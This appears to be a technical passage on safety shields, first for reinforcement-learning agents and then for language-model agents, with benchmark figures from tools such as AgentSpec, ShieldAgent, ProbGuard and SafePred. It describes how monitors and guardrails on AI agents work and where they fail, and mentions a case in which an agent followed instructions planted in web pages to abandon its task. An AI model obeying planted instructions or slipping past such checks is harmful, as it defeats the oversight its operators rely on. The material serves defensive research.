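Filters and shields reduce the simulated data available for training, lower the agent's reward and add computing time. Each of these effects needs its own measurement, because an agent can have a perfect safety record without doing its task.

### Discarded rollouts

If each simulated step has an independent 2% risk of a violation, a rollout of n steps has no violations with probability 0.98ⁿ. A filter that drops every violating rollout then keeps 36% of 50-step rollouts and 13% of 100-step ones. On average, it has to start 2.7 rollouts for each 50-step rollout it keeps, and 7.5 for each 100-step one.

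A simulation can stop at the first violation because the filter will drop that rollout anyway. If the risk of a violation is p per step, a rollout of at most n steps then lasts (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p steps on average. With a 2% risk per step and a 100-step limit, the average is 43 steps. The table shows how much early stopping and a safer sampling policy each save.

| Rollout length | Risk per step | Share kept | Steps simulated per rollout kept | The same, stopping at the first violation |
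|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 36% | 137 | 87 |
| 100 | 2% | 13% | 754 | 327 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 78% | 64 | 57 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 61% | 165 | 130 |

Reducing the risk of a violation to 0.5% avoids more waste than early stopping does. A designer can reduce the risk by running a shield inside the model, though the policy then collects less data near the constraint. Ending a rollout at the violation, applying a penalty and keeping the earlier steps wastes no simulated steps, and it avoids the survivorship bias that comes from discarding trajectories that crash.

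### Lost reward

A comparison with an unshielded policy alone blames the shield for losing reward that no safe policy could have earned. The loss has two parts:

R_free − R_shield = (R_free − R_safe) + (R_safe − R_shield)

R_free is the return of the unshielded policy, R_safe the return of the best safe policy, and R_shield the return of the shielded agent. The agent loses R_free − R_safe to the constraint and a further R_safe − R_shield to caution, and a better model, shield or training method could reduce this second loss.

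R_safe is usually unknown. In a test environment, it can be estimated by the reward earned with a shield built from the true probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues used such an "oracle" shield as a benchmark. The oracle may earn less than the best safe policy, for example because it divides the permitted risk badly. Using it as the estimate then overstates the reward lost to the safety constraint and understates the reward lost to caution.

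Some of the loss can come from training the policy without its shield. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) had a simulated drone follow a figure-eight path. The maximum return was 250, but the position limits were 5% smaller than the path, so no safe policy could reach it. A policy trained without the filter scored 222 without it and 200 once they added it. A policy trained behind the filter, with safe starting states and a penalty for corrections, scored 214. Training behind the filter recovered 14 of the 22 points lost to the filter, although returns varied by about that much between starting states and training runs.

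In tests on a real drone, the same change raised the return from 264 to 316 out of 375. A policy trained without the filter but with a penalty for violations earned 312, so most of the improvement didn't require filtered training.

### Reading a benchmark: RECREG

Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG, the shielding method described earlier, with several alternatives on tasks from MASA-Safe-RL. Goodall and colleagues describe the library as open-source and designed for modular experiments in safe reinforcement learning. The table shows the return and the probability of completing an episode without a violation, averaged over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs. Each column heading gives the required safety.

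| Method | Media streaming (96%) | Bridge crossing (95%) | Colour bomb (99%) | Mini-Pacman (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no protection | −0.02 / 0% | 0.30 / 36.8% | 32.7 / 0% | 0.989 / 39.6% |
| Q-learning, fixed penalty | −22.3 / 97.5% | 0.998 / 99.8% | 22.4 / 94.7% | 0.925 / 88.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −25.0 / 99.0% | 0 / 95.9% | 19.1 / 96.8% | 0.978 / 89.1% |
| CPO | −23.2 / 95.7% | 0 / 98.2% | 11.3 / 97.4% | 0.485 / 97.3% |
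| Safe Exploration Mask | −40.0 / 100% | 0.924 / 92.7% | 14.8 / 2.2% | 0.980 / 38.6% |
| RECREG, learned risks | −21.7 / 96.1% | 0.998 / 99.8% | 26.5 / 97.9% | 0.912 / 89.4% |
| RECREG, learned model | −22.9 / 98.5% | 0.997 / 99.8% | 23.2 / 99.6% | 0.063 / 98.4% |
| RECREG, exact model | −21.4 / 95.1% | 1.00 / 100% | 26.3 / 99.7% | 0.995 / 99.7% |

The Safe Exploration Mask learns how close each action comes to danger and suppresses the risky ones. Goodall and Belardinelli also tested Recovery RL, but they published its results only as a chart. They report that safety varied more from task to task with the alternatives than with RECREG, and that the alternatives that met the safety requirement often earned less reward.

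A sensible way to read the table is to compare returns only among methods that meet the safety requirement. In Mini-Pacman, only the exact version of RECREG clearly meets it.

Reports of a high safety score should also include the return, because an agent can be safe while failing at its task. On the bridge, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian met the safety requirement but never reached the goal. In media streaming, the mask was perfectly safe but had the worst possible return, −40, because it chose the penalized "refill quickly" action at all 40 steps.

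The exact version makes it possible to split the lost reward. In media streaming, safety itself cost about 21 points and learning the model cost another 1.5. In colour bomb, the corresponding losses were 6.4 and 3.1. In Mini-Pacman, the constraint cost nothing measurable, while learning the model cost 0.93 of a possible 1. A designer should relax the rule or accept the loss in media streaming, but look for a better model in Mini-Pacman. (On the bridge, the unprotected learner earned less than the shielded ones, so it doesn't give an upper limit on the return.)

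Shielding did not always outperform the alternatives. Q-learning with a fixed penalty matched RECREG on the bridge and came close in media streaming. On a simpler colour-bomb task that required 95% safety, CPO earned the full return of 1 with 96.3% safety, while RECREG with learned risks earned 0.935 with 99.6% safety.

The ranking also depends on the required safety level. For the colour-bomb task in the table, the results list a requirement of 99%, but the description of the environment gives 97.5%. RECREG with learned risks meets only the 97.5% requirement. The averages cover only the end of training, so they exclude violations from earlier episodes.

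### Computation and interventions

A shield has to finish before the agent's next action is due, so its slowest decision matters more than its average. RECREG's speed depends heavily on how it obtains the risks. In Mini-Pacman, it ran at about 2,600 steps per second with exact or learned risks, about 250 when it calculated the risks from a learned model at each step, and about 27 when it estimated them from 10,000 sampled rollouts. At about 37 milliseconds per step, the last method would be too slow for Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulated drone, which needed a decision every 20 milliseconds.

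Extra computation during training can be worthwhile. Filtered training of that drone took 11.6 milliseconds per step instead of 2.3, but the drone needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200, so the total computing time only doubled. The share of training steps with a violation fell from 82.8% to 0.22%. The remaining violations occurred because the filter used softened constraints, which let it return an action even when no plan met the original limits.

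Repeated checks can also take up time after training. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares shielding with a method that repairs the system once for each new obstacle. Over 200 runs of one benchmark, shielding took 573 seconds and the repair method took 96. Depending on the configuration, the shield intervened between 241 and 1,354 times, or about 1 to 7 times per run.

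Raw intervention counts are hard to compare, so a tester should divide them by the number of steps and record how much the shield changed each action. A more useful measure is the share of interventions that were unnecessary. To estimate it, the tester runs each rejected action in a more accurate simulator, then runs the backup policy, and counts how often the system stays safe.

A shield may also leave the agent with no permitted action. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, count these runs as "stuck", separately from safe and failed runs. In one of their tests, a simulated aircraft had to taxi along a runway, guided by an unreliable camera system. The table shows three of their shields, each at the setting that gave it the fewest failures.

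| What the shield considers | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest observation | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| One estimate based on all observations | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| The worst case over a range of estimates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The first shield had the lowest failure rate but never completed a run. The third completed the most runs, but its calculations were too slow for two of the four test tasks.

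### Tests before deployment

#### False-safe verdicts

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 proposed actions in a more accurate simulator, following each with the backup policy. One hundred lead to a violation, and the shield had approved 10 of those, so it missed 10% of the dangerous actions. If it approved 9,000 actions in total, only about 0.1% of its approvals were wrong. The tester should report both rates, because adding thousands of easy cases lowers the second without improving the shield. As with planners, the test should include the actions the agent actually selects.

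A tester can't execute dangerous actions on a real system, but can measure prediction errors in recorded data. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) show how to turn those errors into a safety estimate in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield checks simulated advice on insulin and meals for people with diabetes. Blood glucose below 70 mg/dL is unsafe, so the shield uses a threshold of 80 to leave a margin of 10. If the model overestimates glucose by more than 10 at some point in a fraction α of cases, an approved action keeps glucose at 70 or above with probability at least 1 − α.

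The tester can estimate α by counting the recorded trajectories that contain such an error. The average error is not enough, because a model with an average error of 3 mg/dL can occasionally be wrong by 20 mg/dL. The estimate covers only approved actions, but this shield makes rejected actions less likely without ruling them out.

#### Different dynamics

The tester should change friction, mass, delays and anything else that may differ in use, separately and together. Kwon and colleagues trained eight safe-learning algorithms on one simulated patient per age group and tested them on others. For seven of the eight, the share of time with glucose in the target range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth already performed badly on the training patient.

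Shielding recovered much of this loss in some groups. For type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, it raised time in range by about 14 points for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. Without a pump, it raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 4.5 points but made glucose more variable, which a tester who measured only time in range would miss. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made results worse, because its corrections for high glucose caused low glucose, which it then corrected with food.

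#### Starts near the edge

Most random starting states are too easy to test a shield well. A car travelling at 10 m/s should start 10.1, 10.5 and 11 metres from an obstacle in different tests, rather than 100 metres away. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found safe starting states by drawing states at random and keeping those from which the filter could find a safe plan. A tester could do the same but keep only the states with the smallest margins. Because the filter uses its own model to select these states, some may actually be irrecoverable, and testing can reveal them. The tester should also start a few runs just outside the safe set to see what the fallback does.

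Designers also sometimes turn the protection off near the edge of the safe region. Kwon and colleagues' shield stops checking predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small prediction errors in that range made the shield recommend food too often. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and gives carbohydrates. Tests that rarely enter the 60–80 range provide little evidence about how the unshielded policy behaves there.

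#### Missing sensors and time

Tests of the backup policy should also include frozen sensor readings, missing measurements, weak brakes and computations that finish too late. Suppose the shield orders full braking 10.5 metres from an obstacle, but the command arrives 0.2 seconds late. The car then has 8.5 metres left but needs 10 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 3.9 m/s. A test without the delay would show the car stopping half a metre before the obstacle.

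Tests with random sensor faults may miss the worst combination, so Scarbro and Mangal searched for the error rates, within the range their data allowed, that caused the most failures. In the taxiing task, the worst-case shield's failure rate rose only from 25.5% to 27%, but its stuck rate rose from 21.5% to 34.5%. The failure rate of a shield that needed less computation, because it sampled only some of the possible estimates, rose from 26.5% to 34.5%.

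#### What 300 clean trials show

If a system fails in 1% of trials, the probability of no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. A system with a failure rate of 0.5% would have no failures 22% of the time. In general, n trials without a failure let the tester rule out rates above about 3/n, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

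A delivery company making 1,000 trips a day could still have almost ten failures daily with a failure rate just under 1%. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew each controller five times on the real drone. Five perfect flights would rule out only failure rates above 45%.

The trials must be independent and resemble real use. Neither 300 steps of one drive nor 300 repeats of the same start in a deterministic simulator count as 300 independent trials. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

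### Diagnosing common faults

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant interventions | Policy trained without the shield; margin too wide; weak backup policy | Execute rejected actions in a better simulator. If most are safe, the shield is too strict. If not, retrain the policy with a penalty for corrections. |
| Agent stands still | Shield blocks every useful route; safety penalty too large; backup policy never gives control back | Run the agent with an exact model or a looser limit. If it still stands still, look at the reward and the training. |
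| No allowed action | Start outside the safe set; contradictory constraints; too little data; solver failure | Test the starting state, then remove constraints one at a time. |
| Violations without interventions | Wrong model; short horizon; unsafe state labelled safe; faulty sensor | Run the recorded actions through the model. If the prediction stays safe, check the model and sensors. If it reaches the same state, check the label and horizon. |
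| Violations during interventions | Shield acts too late; backup policy fails | Compare the time of the first intervention with the last moment at which the backup could have succeeded. |

Constant interventions can also cause the chattering described earlier. In the simulated drone tests, training behind the filter more than halved the rate at which the motor commands changed. Larger penalties for corrections made the flight even smoother, but the largest penalty also lowered the return.

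### Monitoring prediction error in use

A deployed agent can compare each state it predicts with the state it then observes. If the shield's guarantee assumes that the prediction error never exceeds w, a single larger error shows that the assumption is false, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

The largest one-step error that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured was 0.02 for their simulated drone and 0.13 for the real one, which used a simpler model. Because the real measurements included many outliers, they set the filter's limit at the mean plus three standard deviations, or 0.05. This made the filter less cautious, but the formal guarantee no longer covered the largest errors they had measured. Even if the errors followed a bell curve, about 1 step in 740 would exceed such a limit, or about one in every two flights of 375 steps.

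The monitor therefore needs two alarms, one for a single large error and one for a gradual rise in errors. A large error calls for an immediate response, such as slowing down or handing control to a simpler backup. A rising average error, or more frequent breaches of the limit, suggests a gradual change such as worn brakes, and the designer should widen the margin or update the model. A rise in the intervention rate can also be an early sign of such a change, but a shield with a wrong model may intervene no more often than before.

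As in the earlier example of ice, prediction error can't reveal a problem with the brakes if the car has not used them. Braking briefly and gently on a clear road would provide the missing measurement, but it might not show how the brakes perform at full force.

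## Checking the actions of language-model agents in advance

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it run commands, edit files, use websites or send messages. A shield for such an agent lacks much of the information that a shield for a car or a drone can use. The agent can propose any command it can write, so the shield can't list the safe ones in advance. There is also no useful measure of distance between commands, so the shield usually asks the agent for another proposal instead of moving to the nearest safe action. The shield observes only part of the state, such as one screen or one folder. It isn't given a transition model, and the constraint it enforces may be a sentence in a company handbook.

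### One deletion, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a company server. The agent finds 40 gigabytes of old log files and proposes a command to delete them. Company policy says that staff must keep any records an auditor might need. A shield could proceed as follows:

1. Translate the rule into something a program can test, such as "never delete a log file unless a copy exists elsewhere".
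2. Look for missing information. The folder listing doesn't show whether a copy exists, so the shield has to search for one or assume there is none.
3. Predict the consequences. The server will have more free space, but nobody will be able to reconstruct what happened on it.
4. Give a verdict. The shield finds no copy, so the command breaks the rule.
5. Block the command and explain why. The agent then proposes moving the logs to an archive, and the shield checks that command from the beginning. After several rejections, it stops the agent or asks the user.

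Deleting the only copy of the logs can put the company in an irrecoverable state even though no auditor has asked for them yet, because the agent cannot restore them later.

### Rules checked before each action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule for the log files could trigger when the agent is about to run code, check whether the code contains a destructive command such as "rm", and respond by asking the user. AgentSpec makes no predictions itself, so whoever writes the rule has to foresee the danger. A condition that looks only for "rm" would miss a script that overwrites the logs with empty files.

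Wang and colleagues tested the rules on 750 risky requests from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark that covers 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In 58 of the 89 unflagged cases, the code didn't contain the requested flaw. Excluding those 58 cases, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless.

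The agent refused all 30 requests to delete sensitive files, so the test doesn't show whether the deletion rule works. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code. Some of its rules covered only the files and folders in its examples, so they missed similar ones.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract rules from whole policy documents and rewrite them in temporal logic. Before each action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules, gathers the facts they depend on and checks the rules against those facts. Some extracted rules are inaccurate or unimportant, so it gives each rule a weight learned from labelled examples. It then compares how well the situation fits the weighted rules with and without the action, and blocks the action if it would make the fit too much worse.

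ShieldAgent's verdicts were correct about 91% of the time on a benchmark of 3,110 samples from six web environments. When it guided a live web agent on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 23% to 51%.

### Probabilities learned from logs

Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, which first appeared as Pro2Guard, estimate how likely an agent is to get into trouble from its present state. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts to describe the state, such as whether the logs have a copy. ProbGuard then counts how often each state followed another in the agent's past runs:

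P(s′|s) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k)

Here n(s) is the number of recorded moves from state s, n(s, s′) is the number that led to s′, and k is the number of possible next states. Adding 1 to each count gives a nonzero probability to events that are possible but missing from the logs.

Suppose the agent found logs without a copy on 20 past occasions. It deleted them straight away on 12 and made a copy first on 8. Adding one to the count for each of the two possible next states gives an estimated probability of unsafe deletion of 13/22, or 59%. If copying always prevents a violation, the agent has a 41% chance of staying safe. A monitor that requires at least a 90% chance of safety will intervene as soon as the agent finds the logs, before it proposes a command.

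This model describes the agent's usual behavior, so it can't distinguish a careful command from a careless one until the recorded state changes. A developer who switches to another language model also needs new logs.

The table shows results for a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini. The threshold is the lowest probability of staying safe that the monitor accepts.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
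|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |

At the 50% threshold, warning the agent worked better on both measures than stopping it. The strictest setting prevented most unsafe behaviour, but it also reduced the number of tasks the robot completed by more than 80%.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also tested the monitor on driving software that doesn't use a language model. The earliest warning came 38.7 seconds before a violation, at a threshold of 70%, but that threshold also produced false alarms on every safe drive. A 30% threshold produced no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. They built each model from only 30 runs. They would have needed between 185 and 1,016 runs to guarantee, with 95%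 confidence, that the estimated probability was accurate to within 10 percentage points.

### Language models that predict consequences

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the world model. The model receives the screen, the proposed action, the recent history and the safety policies. It predicts the immediate change and, separately, the longer-term effect on the task, including whether the change is irreversible (the prompt's example is deleting a file). SafePred doesn't simulate a long sequence of screens, because errors would accumulate. If the predicted consequences break a policy badly enough, SafePred explains the problem and has the agent revise its plan.

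This design could flag the deletion of the logs even without a rule about log files, as long as a general policy covered the harm. *SeerGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that operate phone apps. It screens the user's instruction first and then predicts the consequences of each action.

SafePred's tests used an agent based on GPT-4o. The share of tasks in which the agent complied with policy rose from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and from 55% to 98% on WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages. The agent also completed more tasks on both benchmarks, probably because the feedback helped it plan.

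The evidence on delayed harm is much weaker. OS-Harm had 44 tasks with long-term risks, and the unprotected agent already complied on 41. With SafePred, it complied on all 44.

SafePred's case studies also show that stopping, the usual fallback, isn't always safe. In one, the agent decided to follow planted instructions to abandon its task, and SafePred rejected the decision.

The table brings together the main results for the four systems. Their test sets and agents differ, so it can't rank them.

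| System | Test set | Effect on violations | Useful work blocked or lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Household robot tasks | Hazardous tasks completed fell to zero in all ten categories | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | About 1 ms per check |
| ShieldAgent | Recorded web-agent runs | 91% of verdicts correct | 4.8% false positives | 31–34 seconds per sample |
| ProbGuard, with warnings | Household robot tasks | Unsafe behaviour fell from 40.6% to 14.1% | Tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 47.7% | Under 50 ms per decision |
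| SafePred | OS-Harm | Policy compliance rose from 87% to 99% | 4.5% of safe steps flagged, measured on WASP | Average latency about three times as long |

AgentSpec's figure does not include the time a user takes to answer. A delay of half a minute might be acceptable before an agent deletes a company's records, but not before every click.

### Whether the predictions are what helps

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on newer models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They compared agents without a predictor, agents that could consult one, and agents whose actions had to pass a predictive check. The table compares the first and last groups. The digital score, out of 100, measures how well agents kept to limits on tools, files and information.

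| Model | Digital safety score: no check / check | Household tasks completed safely: no check / check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 85.1 | 23.0% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 72.2 | 20.4% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 74.5 | 28.3% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 78.3 | 27.5% / 26.0% |

The compulsory check improved all four models' scores on the digital tasks, but raised safe completion of the household tasks for only one. It used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) for the digital tasks and 3.2 times as many for the household tasks. Making the check optional didn't solve the problem, because agents often ignored the predictor. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted it on the household tasks.

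The predictions were unreliable. Most recorded actions were safe, so a predictor could be accurate overall while missing many of the dangerous ones. Several predictors detected far fewer risks when predicting beyond the next action.

Zhao and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5-27B reversed predictions in place of the real ones. Its safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7, so a guard can improve a safety score just by obstructing the agent's tasks.

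They also tried running each action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, to see its actual result. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with predictions. Like the next-state check for the braking car, a sandbox shows only the immediate result of an action. It would correctly show that deleting the logs frees 40 gigabytes, but not that an auditor will ask for them next month.

### The proposal for Guaranteed Safe AI

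*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, extends the idea of checking against a model to AI systems in general. In its proposal, a world model describes how the AI system affects the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. The drone shield computed earlier is a small example, with a windy grid as the world model and "never hit a building" as the specification.

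Supporters argue that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical. Above some level of risk, they want developers to have to show that a system is safe. A proof could be stronger evidence than testing because it covers every case in the model, including ones that testers would not think to try. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also argues that systems with such guarantees could compete with systems that lack them.

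The main objection is that nobody has an adequate model of the physical and social world. The drone's model needs only buildings and wind, but an agent that sends emails affects the world through the people who read them, and no known equations predict what those people will do. "Harm" is also hard to define in terms a model can calculate. If the model leaves out something important, the system can be dangerous even if the proof is correct, like the car whose shield assumed dry roads. Language models can make predictions about open-ended situations, but Zhao and colleagues found that they miss risks that are only a few actions away.

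An incomplete model may still be useful if it represents what its builders don't know. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann wants models to include uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. Robust shields do something similar by guarding against the worst probabilities in a range. But if the range has to include everything a person might do in response to an email, the verifier may reject every useful action.

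Another reply is to watch for signs that the model is wrong. Ammann proposes monitors that compare observations with the model, and systems that combine a main controller with a monitor and a backup, like the simplex architecture. As with the car on ice, though, the warning may come too late, especially if the action cannot be undone.

The most convincing reply narrows the claim to things that people can model well, such as software. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Such proofs have taken enormous effort, which AI could reduce. A small, trusted program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. People still have to decide whether the specification and assumptions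 are right. This reply is strong for a file system or a network protocol, but it doesn't answer the objection for an agent that deals with people.

### The British research programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, is putting these ideas into practice through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's page. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that a "gatekeeper", in effect a shield with a proof, should always stand between powerful AI and the world.

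In November 2025, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building general tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, attributed the decision to the speed of AI progress. The programme later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application, though first-round projects could finish.

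Nora Ammann has since become director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It focuses more on verifying the software and control systems that AI helps to build than on containing the AI itself. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
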